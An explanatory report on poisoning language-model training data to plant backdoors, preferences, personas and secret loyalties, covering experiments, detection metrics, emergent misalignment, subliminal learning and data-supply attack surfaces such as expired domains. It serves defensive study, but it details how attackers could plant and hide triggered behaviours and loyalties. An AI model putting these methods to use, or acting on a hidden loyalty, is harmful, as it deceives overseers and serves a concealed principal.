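# Poisoned training data and hidden goals in language models: judging the risk, screening, testing and removal

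## What poisoned training data is and how it can plant a behaviour

Data poisoning means placing examples in a machine-learning model's training data in order to change how the model behaves. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns its behaviour from trillions of words of text from the web and elsewhere, and then from much smaller collections of conversations, ratings and exercises. People who do not work for the developer write a great deal of this text, so an attacker can write a page or a conversation designed to change the model's behaviour. If it reaches the training data, the developer trains the behaviour into the model, and the attacker never needs access to the model. A document or conversation placed in this way is called a poisoned example, and all other data is called clean.

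### Who supplies the data, and what the model learns from it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a passage of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights in stages that differ in who supplies the data.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it, and the training program shifts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Formally, training lowers the loss

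$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. From this the model picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and styles of writing. Nothing in the formula separates a true sentence from a false one, or an honest author from a dishonest one.

The Allen Institute for AI, which releases its models together with their data, gives the best public view of the whole training sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled web sources and academic PDFs, then on a further 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question-answering, and finally on long documents for a short stage. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about nine. Commercial developers disclose less, but the outline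 is similar. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, from sources that include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own crawler, partner organisations and synthetic text from earlier OpenAI models. In pretraining, developers therefore use text from many people they don't know.

A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into a good one. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees prompts paired with good responses. The loss is the same as before, except that in a common set-up only the response counts. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which describes the training of an agent that searches and writes reports, multiplies each token's term in the loss by 1 for the assistant's tokens and by 0 for instructions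 and tool output. The examples can come from hired writers, other models and ordinary users. OpenAI reports using work by experienced professionals and, subject to privacy settings, conversations from ChatGPT and Codex. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chats and coding sessions from users who send feedback or allow the use. Neither summary links the user data to a particular stage of training.

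In preference training, someone compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe the classic procedure. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, so that $r(p, x_{\text{chosen}}) > r(p, x_{\text{rejected}})$ for each prompt $p$. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write responses that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, learns from the pairs without a reward model. Crowd workers often supply the comparisons. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers, engaged through outside platforms, who help with preference selection. Rando and Tramèr's attacker is a crowd worker who marks the harmful response as better whenever the prompt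 contains a secret word. This reverses the inequality for those prompts. They corrupted the reward model fairly easily, but carrying the effect through to the language model was much harder because the attacker cannot choose what the language model writes during reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning does not have to use human preferences. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a version in which a fixed rule replaces the reward model. For example, a program might check the model's answer to a mathematics problem. *Marco DeepResearch* samples a group of attempts at each question, has other language models judge them, and reinforces each attempt according to how it compares with the rest of its group. Because the model learns from its own text, outsiders have less control over the words it is trained on, but whoever supplies the problems, the checking program or the judge still influences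 what it learns to do.

Safety training, the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave well, can use any of these methods.

### A backdoor and its trigger

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a situation.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with some poisoned texts mixed in. Each poisoned text switched from English to German after a certain phrase. The resulting model wrote English as before, but switched to German when the phrase appeared.

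The loss function explains why this works. In clean text, English nearly always follows English, so the model gives German words a low probability. In the poisoned texts, German follows one particular phrase, so the model can lower its loss on them by making German likely after that phrase. Because the phrase is rare or absent in the clean data, this barely raises the loss there. Training on the clean data keeps English likely everywhere else. Both behaviours are stored in the same weights, so the backdoor has no separate line of code that a reviewer could find and delete.

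Souly and colleagues chose the language switch because anyone can see whether it has happened, and because greater capability alone does not improve a model's score on it. A trigger can also produce worse behaviour. In their fine-tuning experiments, a version of Meta's Llama refused harmful requests as usual but complied when the trigger followed the request.

Poisoning does not always involve a trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested four attacks, three of which were backdoors. The fourth had no trigger and changed what the model told any user who asked for certain comparisons, such as which of two products was better or which of two rivers was longer. A hidden goal, such as a secret loyalty to a person, company or state, would affect the model's behaviour in many more situations.

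### Why ordinary tests miss it

Developers usually test a model by running it on fixed sets of questions and counting the correct answers. Unless one of those questions happens to contain the trigger, the score measures only the behaviour that the attacker did not change.

Two studies support this. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoored Pythia model and its clean counterpart on eight standard benchmarks. The largest difference was one percentage point, and the backdoored model did very slightly better on four benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues built models that produced gibberish after a trigger. Without the trigger, their output was indistinguishable from that of unpoisoned models on the same measure.

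Adding more questions of the same kind does not help much. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-word phrases, and a tester who tried a million a day would need more than 300,000 years to try them all. A poisoned belief is easier to find, since a tester only has to ask about the right topic, though someone still has to think of that topic.

### Measuring a planted behaviour

An experimenter who planted a backdoor knows its trigger, and so can take measurements that an ordinary tester cannot. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the planted behaviour appears when it should, which for a backdoor means when the trigger is present. Souly and colleagues also report two other figures. Clean accuracy is the share of tests without the trigger in which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing something similar to the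 trigger but distinct from it.

Researchers measure the amount of poison either by the number of poisoned examples or by the poisoning rate, which is poisoned data as a share of all training data. The results below are invented and are for the language-switching backdoor, with 200 test prompts of each kind.

| | Model A | Model B | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training documents | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
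| Poisoned examples | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Poisoning rate | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0% |
| German replies, trigger present | 184 | 180 | 1 |
| German replies, near miss | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| German replies, no trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack success rate | 92% | 90% | 0.5% (baseline) |
| Near-trigger accuracy | 85% | 97% | 99.5% |
| Clean accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Someone who sees only the bottom row would approve all three models. The unpoisoned model is needed to show how often the behaviour occurs by chance, since one German reply in 200 is not a sign of an attack.

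The two poisoned models differ in near-trigger accuracy. Model A's backdoor also activates on 15% of the near misses, so an auditor who guessed something close to the trigger might find it. Model B's backdoor is more precise and harder to find, so high near-trigger accuracy helps the attacker. In the real Pythia experiments, near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat right after the poisoning and recovered quickly with further clean training, which left the backdoor better hidden than at the start.

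Models A and B were trained on the same number of poisoned examples, but at rates that differ tenfold. Whether the number or the rate matters depends on what an attacker can do. At a fixed rate of 0.1%, which Zhang and colleagues mostly used, an attacker must supply a billion tokens to poison a trillion-token dataset, and more as the dataset grows. If a fixed number is enough, the attacker doesn't need more text for a bigger dataset. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for models of very different sizes.

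Attack success rates from different experiments are not always comparable, and the same percentage can represent quite different amounts of harm. A change of language is easy to see. To identify gibberish, Zhang and colleagues had to set a threshold for how improbable the text was under another model. For beliefs, they checked which of two answers had the higher probability under the poisoned model.

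### Early history, 2017 to 2023

Backdoors in neural networks are older than chatbots. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train an image classifier. When stop signs carried a small sticker, the trigger, the paper's poisoned traffic-sign detector classified more than 90% of them as speed-limit signs. The version triggered by a yellow square had an average accuracy of 89.3% on clean pictures, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned detector, so the customer would not have noticed the problem by testing it on their own pictures. Some of the effect survived retraining on Swedish signs, where accuracy was 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger.

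That attacker controlled the whole training process. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data and could only add some pictures to it. Adding about 50 pictures to a face-recognition dataset of some 600,000 made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. One trigger was a specific pair of reading glasses. The model identified anyone wearing them as a person the attacker had chosen, while a different pair had no effect.

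Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to text in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. With 50 poisoned examples among about 67,000, they made a film-review classifier label as positive 49% of negative sentences that contained a certain film title. Accuracy on other reviews fell at most from 94.8% to 94.7%. None of the poisoned examples mentioned the title, so a defender could not find them by searching for it.

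In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied models fine-tuned to follow many kinds of instruction. They found that as few as 100 poisoned examples in some training tasks could affect tasks that had no poisoned examples. The larger models they tried were more susceptible.

These experiments showed that backdoors are possible and that tests on clean inputs can miss them. But the models were small by present standards and did not go through the many later stages of training that current assistants do, so the numbers are a poor guide to what an attack on a current assistant would need.

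### Prompt injection and weight editing

Prompt injection also relies on text planted by an attacker, and the same web page could in principle be used for both injection and poisoning. For an injection, the attacker puts instructions into something that a model will read while it works, such as a web page, an email or a code file, and hopes that the model will follow them. This does not change the finished model's weights, so the effect ordinarily ends once the text is no longer in the model's context. Anthropic therefore tests for prompt injection as a risk of agents in use, when they write code, operate a computer or browse the web. Poisoning changes the weights during training, so every copy of the model carries the result.

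The two can look alike from outside. Zhang and colleagues describe a publisher who puts a trigger on its web pages so that a poisoned model produces gibberish when it retrieves them. The page supplies the trigger, but the model learned the behaviour in training, so an unpoisoned model would process the same page normally.

Someone with access to the model can skip the data and edit the weights. Gu and colleagues allowed their dishonest trainer to set parameters by hand. In one experiment, they multiplied the incoming weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20. The Swedish classifier's accuracy on pictures with the trigger fell from 61.6% to 45.1%, and its accuracy on clean pictures fell by less. Screening the training data cannot catch such an edit, because the edit itself adds no examples. Defenders have to examine the model and control who can alter its files.

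### The defender's tasks in order

Work against poisoning follows the stages of a model's development. The developer first decides which planted behaviours and goals to guard against, since a language switch and a secret loyalty need very different tests. The developer then identifies who can put text into each stage of training and estimates how many poisoned examples would be enough to plant a behaviour. That number determines how fine the screening has to be. Before training, the developer screens the data and records its provenance, meaning where it came from, who changed it and when. Without this record, a planted behaviour discovered later is hard to trace to its source.

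After training, the developer tests whether clean post-training has removed a planted behaviour, and separately checks how reinforcement learning has affected it. The developer then audits the model for undeclared behaviour or goals, and if the audit finds any, tries to remove them and audits again. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model has to start at the audit, without the training data or a record of who supplied it.

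## Deciding which planted behaviours and goals to guard against

No developer can test for everything an attacker might plant. Some planted behaviours would do far more harm than others, and the evidence that poisoned data can produce them ranges from strong to almost nonexistent. It helps to sort them on a scale from giving one fixed response to a trigger up to pursuing a goal by whatever means suit the situation. Preferences, beliefs and personas (the characters in which a model answers) fall in between.

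### From a fixed response to a goal

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes test models for two points low on the scale. The simpler model's training data includes each of 1,200 ordinary instructions twice. One copy has a normal answer, while the other begins with a trigger and has a hostile sentence repeated dozens of times as its answer. The second model answers every question properly but adds a fact or comparison about whales when the trigger is present. Both models have backdoors, but a search for a fixed string would find the hostile sentence and miss the whale references.

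In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues distinguish two properties of planted behaviours that a single scale would combine. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the behaviour appears, from only those containing a particular password to every conversation. Action breadth is the range of things the model may do, from producing one fixed output to doing anything it works out would help its hidden goal. A behaviour is hard to find when its trigger is narrow, and hard to recognise, even when a tester sees it, when the model can choose from many actions.

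| Step | What the model does | Evidence that a model has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gives one set output when the trigger appears | High attack success rate with the trigger, and almost none without it or in an unpoisoned copy |
| Preference or belief | Favours something, or treats a claim as true, in otherwise normal answers | A shift on indirect questions unlike those in training, and no equal shift for comparable things |
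| Persona | Answers as a different character | Several traits change together, on subjects absent from the training data |
| Goal | Takes different actions in different situations, all towards one end | New means when the usual ones are unavailable, and no such action when it would not serve the end |

A model that names the United Kingdom as its favourite country may simply have become more likely to write "United Kingdom", without having acquired a preference for it. To check for this, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), whose *Phantom Transfer* attack plants preferences through data that look harmless, also asked the models to name their least favourite things.

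Showing that a model has a goal takes much more evidence than showing that it has a preference. A model that praises a certain politician whenever the name comes up has a preference. To show a goal, a tester would have to build situations where praise wouldn't help the politician but another action would, such as leaving a damaging fact out of a summary or choosing a supplier that the politician owns. The same situations with another politician's name would serve as the control. One suspicious act is weak evidence, because a fixed habit looks like a goal if the tester only tries situations that fit the habit.

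One of the main concerns in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* is a model at the very top of the scale, which uses its full strategic ability to pursue a hidden goal all the time, without needing a password to trigger it.

### Emergent misalignment

Several experiments suggest that an attacker could plant such a broad behaviour or goal without supplying an example of every unwanted action, which no attacker could do. Training on narrow data sometimes changes behaviour far outside the subject of the data.

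Betley and colleagues published the best-known case in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this dataset gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

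How often this happened depended on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% rate comes from eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and also found it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, again with 6,000 examples each. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries very little information about what character the model should adopt. The team therefore suggests that the broad change is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

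Their analysis of GPT-4o's internal activity supports this. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and ranked the features by how much the fine-tuning had strengthened them. They then tested the top-ranked features by adding or subtracting them. Adding one feature, which they labelled a toxic persona, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, the insecure code strengthens a bad character that the model had learned in pretraining, which would place emergent misalignment at the persona step.

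The effect is less dependable than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with matched models fine-tuned on secure code. Only two were significantly more misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In most of the affected runs, the misalignment appeared only after the model had nearly finished learning to write insecure code, so an attack's success would also depend on how long the developer trains. Large models do seem susceptible. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Experiments on small models may therefore understate the problem. However, most of the datasets that produced the effect were synthetic. When Wang and colleagues used natural human-written data, broad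 misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

These datasets also consisted almost entirely of bad examples, whereas real poison would be mixed with clean data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) made such mixtures. In one version of a 6,000-recipe dataset, 20% of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on this version, gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the researchers moved the same questions to a maritime setting, 8.7% of its answers about boredom on a fishing trip and 4.3% of its answers about making quick money in the maritime industry were misaligned, compared with zero for the ordinary versions of both questions.

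Insecure code had a similar effect. When the training data was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, and the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, GPT-4o was misaligned in 22.3% of answers and GPT-4.1 in 31.2%. Without that request, GPT-4o stayed below 0.4% and GPT-4.1 below 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. Dubiński and colleagues also retested the supposedly harmless teaching dataset and found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the prompts resembled the training data. Nobody designed these backdoors, but mixing in clean data turned a general change of character, which an ordinary test would catch, into one that appears only when the prompt resembles the bad examples in subject or format.

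### Weird generalization and inductive backdoors

A reviewer can recognise insecure code as bad, but would have little reason to remove the data that Betley and colleagues used in later work on what they called weird generalization. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data whose answers were 208 names of American birds, now out of use, from a book published in 1838. The model then adopted a broad nineteenth-century persona. The team also found that facts about Hitler could induce a Hitler persona.

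The effect was much weaker in open models, but Clarke and colleagues found a way to strengthen it. They put one user name in front of 600 examples that used old bird names. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave nineteenth-century answers to 8.1% of prompts containing that name. When they added 20,000 clean examples with other user names and modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%. It reached 77.3% for Google's Gemma-3-4B. The rates stayed low when the prompt contained other names.

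Their explanation is that the model cannot tell from the poisoned examples alone whether the old-fashioned style goes with the task of naming birds or with the user's name. In the clean examples, the task often appears without the old style, so the model links the style to the name instead. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

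In all these cases, something in the training data still corresponds to the trigger. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret tampering with AI systems, describes inductive backdoors, which Betley and colleagues introduced together with weird generalization. In an inductive backdoor, the model arrives at both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from the examples, so neither has to appear in the data. The fishing-trip answers are a partial example, since the training set contained recipes and no trips. Developers therefore can't define the threat with a list of forbidden content, because the list would have to include material that is harmless except for what a model might infer from it.

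### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that training data can pass on a preference even without meaningful text. They gave a teacher model a preference for an animal and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a student model on the rest, and the student acquired the preference. They called this subliminal learning, and in their experiments it worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Draganov and colleagues note that the effect fell almost to zero when Qwen learned from data written by GPT-4o.

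The shared starting point matters for a reason that a short calculation makes clear. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start, and $\theta_0 + \delta$ the teacher's weights after a little training has given it the preference. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output, for some input, with respect to its weights at $\theta_0$. For small $\delta$, the teacher's output on that input differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step is

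$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The product cannot be negative, so the student's weights never move against the change that the teacher underwent, and usually they move partly along with it. Nothing here requires the input to concern animals. If $\delta$ was itself a training step that strengthened the preference, the student's step will, to a first approximation, strengthen it too or leave it alone. A student with different initial weights has a different $J$, and for that student $\delta$ is just an arbitrary direction, so the guarantee is lost.

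The calculation covers small steps and a student trained on the teacher's full output. In practice, students take many steps and often train only on sampled numbers, which carry a noisier signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation. It treats the teacher as close to a random network, which turns a preference into arbitrary patterns in the numbers. Only a student with nearly the same internal structure can recover the preference from those patterns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites the finding that transfer depends largely on the few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would have produced different tokens.

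Shared initialization greatly helps a teacher model pass a preference to a student, but it isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among those was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few gains were much larger, up to 61 points, but the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

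A student can learn from a teacher's next-token probabilities as well as from sampled numbers, and developers often train smaller models on larger ones' probabilities. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way on text the students had written, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. So a developer who trains on another model's output cannot rule out inherited traits just because the two models have different origins.

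Subliminal learning is an imprecise way to plant a specific trait, though. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, and found that related traits often increased more in the student model than the teacher's own trait did. An attacker trying to plant a preference for one city might therefore plant a preference for a related city instead. Nearly all of this work concerns simple preferences, which belong near the bottom of the scale.

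### Documents that state something as fact

In the experiments so far, the model learns from examples of behaviour or from another model's output. A model may also come to act on descriptions of the world in its training documents. Researchers test this with synthetic document fine-tuning. They pick a claim and have a language model write many varied documents that take it for granted, such as news articles, textbook passages and research papers. They then train the target model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining.

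Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed tests of how deeply a model holds an implanted fact, and concluded that such documents often, though not always, implant genuine beliefs. However, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a crisp belief that a tester could look up. A model may repeat a false claim when asked about it but ignore the claim when a practical task depends on it. An attacker who wants to change a model's actions needs it to act on the claim in practical tasks.

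Training a model on documents that only discuss a behaviour can sometimes change how the model behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to reward hack, which means getting a high score by a trick that defeats the purpose of the task. None of the documents demonstrated reward hacking, but the models then did it more or less often depending on what the documents said. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read. Li and colleagues used this to improve behaviour, but it also means that text seen early can change what a model learns from clean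 data later.

Ordinary pretraining text already includes a great deal about AI, much of it unflattering. To find out whether this matters, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models on scenarios that offered one aligned and one misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
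|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios. The bad ones raised misaligned choices by six points, to 51%, but only on the scenarios they covered. Choosing at random would give 50%, so even that result may reflect indifference more than a preference for misaligned choices. To get this effect, the researchers had generated about 2,780 documents of this kind for each of 2,671 scenarios, or about 7.4 million in all, whereas Souly and colleagues needed 250 to plant a simple backdoor.

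After the same post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. However, adding such documents only near the end of pretraining could leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices. Each model was trained only once. The tests were single questions with two options, so they measure a tendency and can't show whether a model would carry out a plan.

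### The argument over secret loyalties

Kwon and colleagues warn about secretly loyal models in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). Such a model advances the interests of a specific actor, whom they call the principal, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. Customers, journalists and regulators can object to a loyalty that a developer writes into its published rules, but not to one that is deliberately hidden from them, so Kwon and colleagues want technical researchers to make secret loyalties a priority.

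One reason to guard against secret loyalties is that influence over a model is very valuable. Models already write code, support military work and help to build their successors. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, considers their role in building successors the nearest danger. A model loyal to an attacker could pass that loyalty on to the next model it trains, and the attacker would never need access again.

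The rest of the argument is that the parts of such an attack exist separately: people can poison web-scale data cheaply, some planted behaviours survive safety training, and traits can pass through filtered data. Kwon and colleagues also point to Grok 4, which in July 2025 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify where it came from. The case shows that a developer can release a model with an undisclosed tilt towards one person, but it isn't evidence that anyone can plant such a tilt, and outsiders noticed this one.

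Banerjee and Aarne also regard sophisticated secret loyalties as the most severe long-term threat, above basic backdoors and systematic political bias, which evaluators can find by repeatedly asking about politics. When they wrote, they judged that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone else, but expected that this might soon change.

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that poisoned pretraining data could give a model a sophisticated loyalty. An outside attacker cannot control whether the poisoned text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or what the model learns from it. A sophisticated loyalty may require precise changes to behaviour, and they think it is unclear whether such an indirect method can make them. They also write in the same report that a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in the capability of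 the model, and that a technique that produces a simple bias now might produce scheming in a more capable model.

These two remarks suggest different conclusions, but they don't contradict each other. A model could be capable enough to serve a hidden principal and still never have learned from scattered web pages that it should. Capability determines how much a loyal model could achieve, but whether poisoning can create the loyalty depends on how models generalise, and the experiments are directly relevant to that question.

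### Testing both sides against the experiments

The results on emergent misalignment weaken the claim that an attacker must control behaviour precisely. A model trained on six thousand pieces of bad code generalised from them to wishing humanity harm, although none of the examples expressed that wish. If a capable model has learned well what it means to be someone's loyal agent, poisoned text might only have to steer it towards that role. The work by Li and colleagues makes this more plausible, since the documents their models were trained on early changed what the models learned from identical training later.

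The model filled in a stock villain, though, of the kind common in fiction and internet forums. Loyalty to one particular person, kept hidden from the developer, is much more specific to learn. The model also revealed its malice in answers to innocent questions, which an attacker would want to avoid. Conditional misalignment solves the problem of exposure, but the cue comes from whatever the bad examples had in common, and it triggers the same general malice.

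*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* notes that someone who tried to train a model to favour Kim Jong Un might get one that supports dictators in general. The essay argues that such spillover probably won't be much of an obstacle, because planted loyalties behaved as intended in *Phantom Transfer* and in Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). This conclusion seems premature. Draganov and colleagues found that models poisoned to favour Catholicism or Stalin also named closely related things as favourites, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* found the same kind of spillover across many traits. Lamerton and Roger did get a precise result, but unlike someone leaving text on the web, they controlled the fine-tuning data, and they included many examples of when the model should not act on the loyalty.

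Lamerton and Roger also provide the most direct comparison of difficulty. Under matched conditions, a backdoor with a fixed trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 training samples. Their narrow loyalty took far longer to learn and reached about 70%, even though it covered only one kind of conversation and one kind of response, encouraging users who already held extreme views. On the scale above, this loyalty lies between a fixed response and a goal.

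The word "loyalty" can be misleading because Kwon and colleagues define it widely enough to include a model that gives one set output after a password, provided the output serves a principal. They say people can already train secret loyalties into open models, which is true of narrow loyalties. The catastrophic scenarios need a model that looks for its own opportunities and chooses its own methods, and Kwon and colleagues leave open whether current techniques can produce one. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* makes a similar distinction between imitating a known persona and reasoning strategically on behalf of a principal.

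The same comment suggests how an attacker might try to cross the gap. Pretraining documents could describe a fictional character with a secret loyalty, and a small amount of fine-tuning could later make the model act as that character. The work by Li and colleagues gives some support for the first step, and the persona experiments give some for the second. Kwon and colleagues say researchers still need to test this kind of multi-stage attack.

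So Banerjee and Aarne's doubt holds up for now. In the closest test of pretraining text, by Tice and colleagues, millions of documents produced a small shift that did not spread to new scenarios. Neither that experiment nor any of the fine-tuning experiments produced a model that pursued a single principal's interests by varied means. Such a result may still be possible, because Tice and colleagues used small models and never tried to plant a loyalty. A larger model might well learn more from the same text.

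### Which threats to plan for

Developers should assume that an outsider can plant a fixed-response backdoor. Experiments have demonstrated this directly with small amounts of poisoned data, and the harm can be serious when the fixed response is insecure code or compliance with dangerous requests.

Planted preferences and false beliefs are also realistic threats, though they are the easiest to test for when they have no trigger. The developer should guard against changes of persona even if there is no attacker, because careless fine-tuning data can cause them. General questions are a poor test for these changes, so the developer should also ask questions that resemble the subject, format and instructions of each fine-tuning dataset. Dubiński and colleagues used such questions to find misalignment that standard tests had missed.

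Demonstrations of secret loyalties have so far relied on fine-tuning, and Banerjee and Aarne note that most post-training data comes from private sources. An attacker would therefore usually need inside access, so the people to worry about are mainly employees, executives and intruders with control over post-training, and much less someone who publishes a web page. A loyalty also has a beneficiary, or principal, so testers can list the possible ones. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts roughly 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials of powerful states and heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list includes every insider with access to training. A developer can run the same scenarios for each name and look for the one that gets special treatment, but can't do this for hidden goals that serve nobody in particular.

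## Finding out who can put text into the training data

After choosing which threats to plan for, the developer lists the model's data sources and works out who can write to each one, when the developer copies it, and what happens to the text between copying and training. The list should include any checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) that the developer downloads and builds on.

| Stage | Source | Who can put something there | What stands in their way |
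|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Crawled web pages | Site owners, and anyone who can post on their sites | Moderation, text extraction, filtering |
| Pretraining | Public datasets and copies of Wikipedia | Owners of the listed web addresses, volunteer editors | Integrity checks, other editors |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Written examples and recorded agent sessions | Hired writers, dataset publishers, anyone who controls a page or file that the agent opens | Review and selection |
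| Preference training | Ratings and comparisons | Hired annotators, users | Limits on one person's share, cross-checking |
| Any stage | Text written by another model | That model's developer, and anyone who has poisoned it | Knowing which model wrote the text |
| Before fine-tuning | Downloaded checkpoint | Its publisher, and anyone who can alter the stored file | Comparison with the original weights |

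### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Some public image datasets list a web address and a caption for each picture instead of storing the picture. Each user downloads the pictures again, perhaps years after the dataset's maker looked at them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this delay. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys a lapsed name can serve anything from the addresses on it.

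The team examined ten image datasets. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million captioned pictures, 0.71% of the pictures were on expired domains. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset for $60, or at least 0.05% for $1,000. Older datasets were more exposed. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48% of the pictures were on expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.32%. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it came out in August 2022, because some of the domains had expired during the almost a year its makers spent collecting it.

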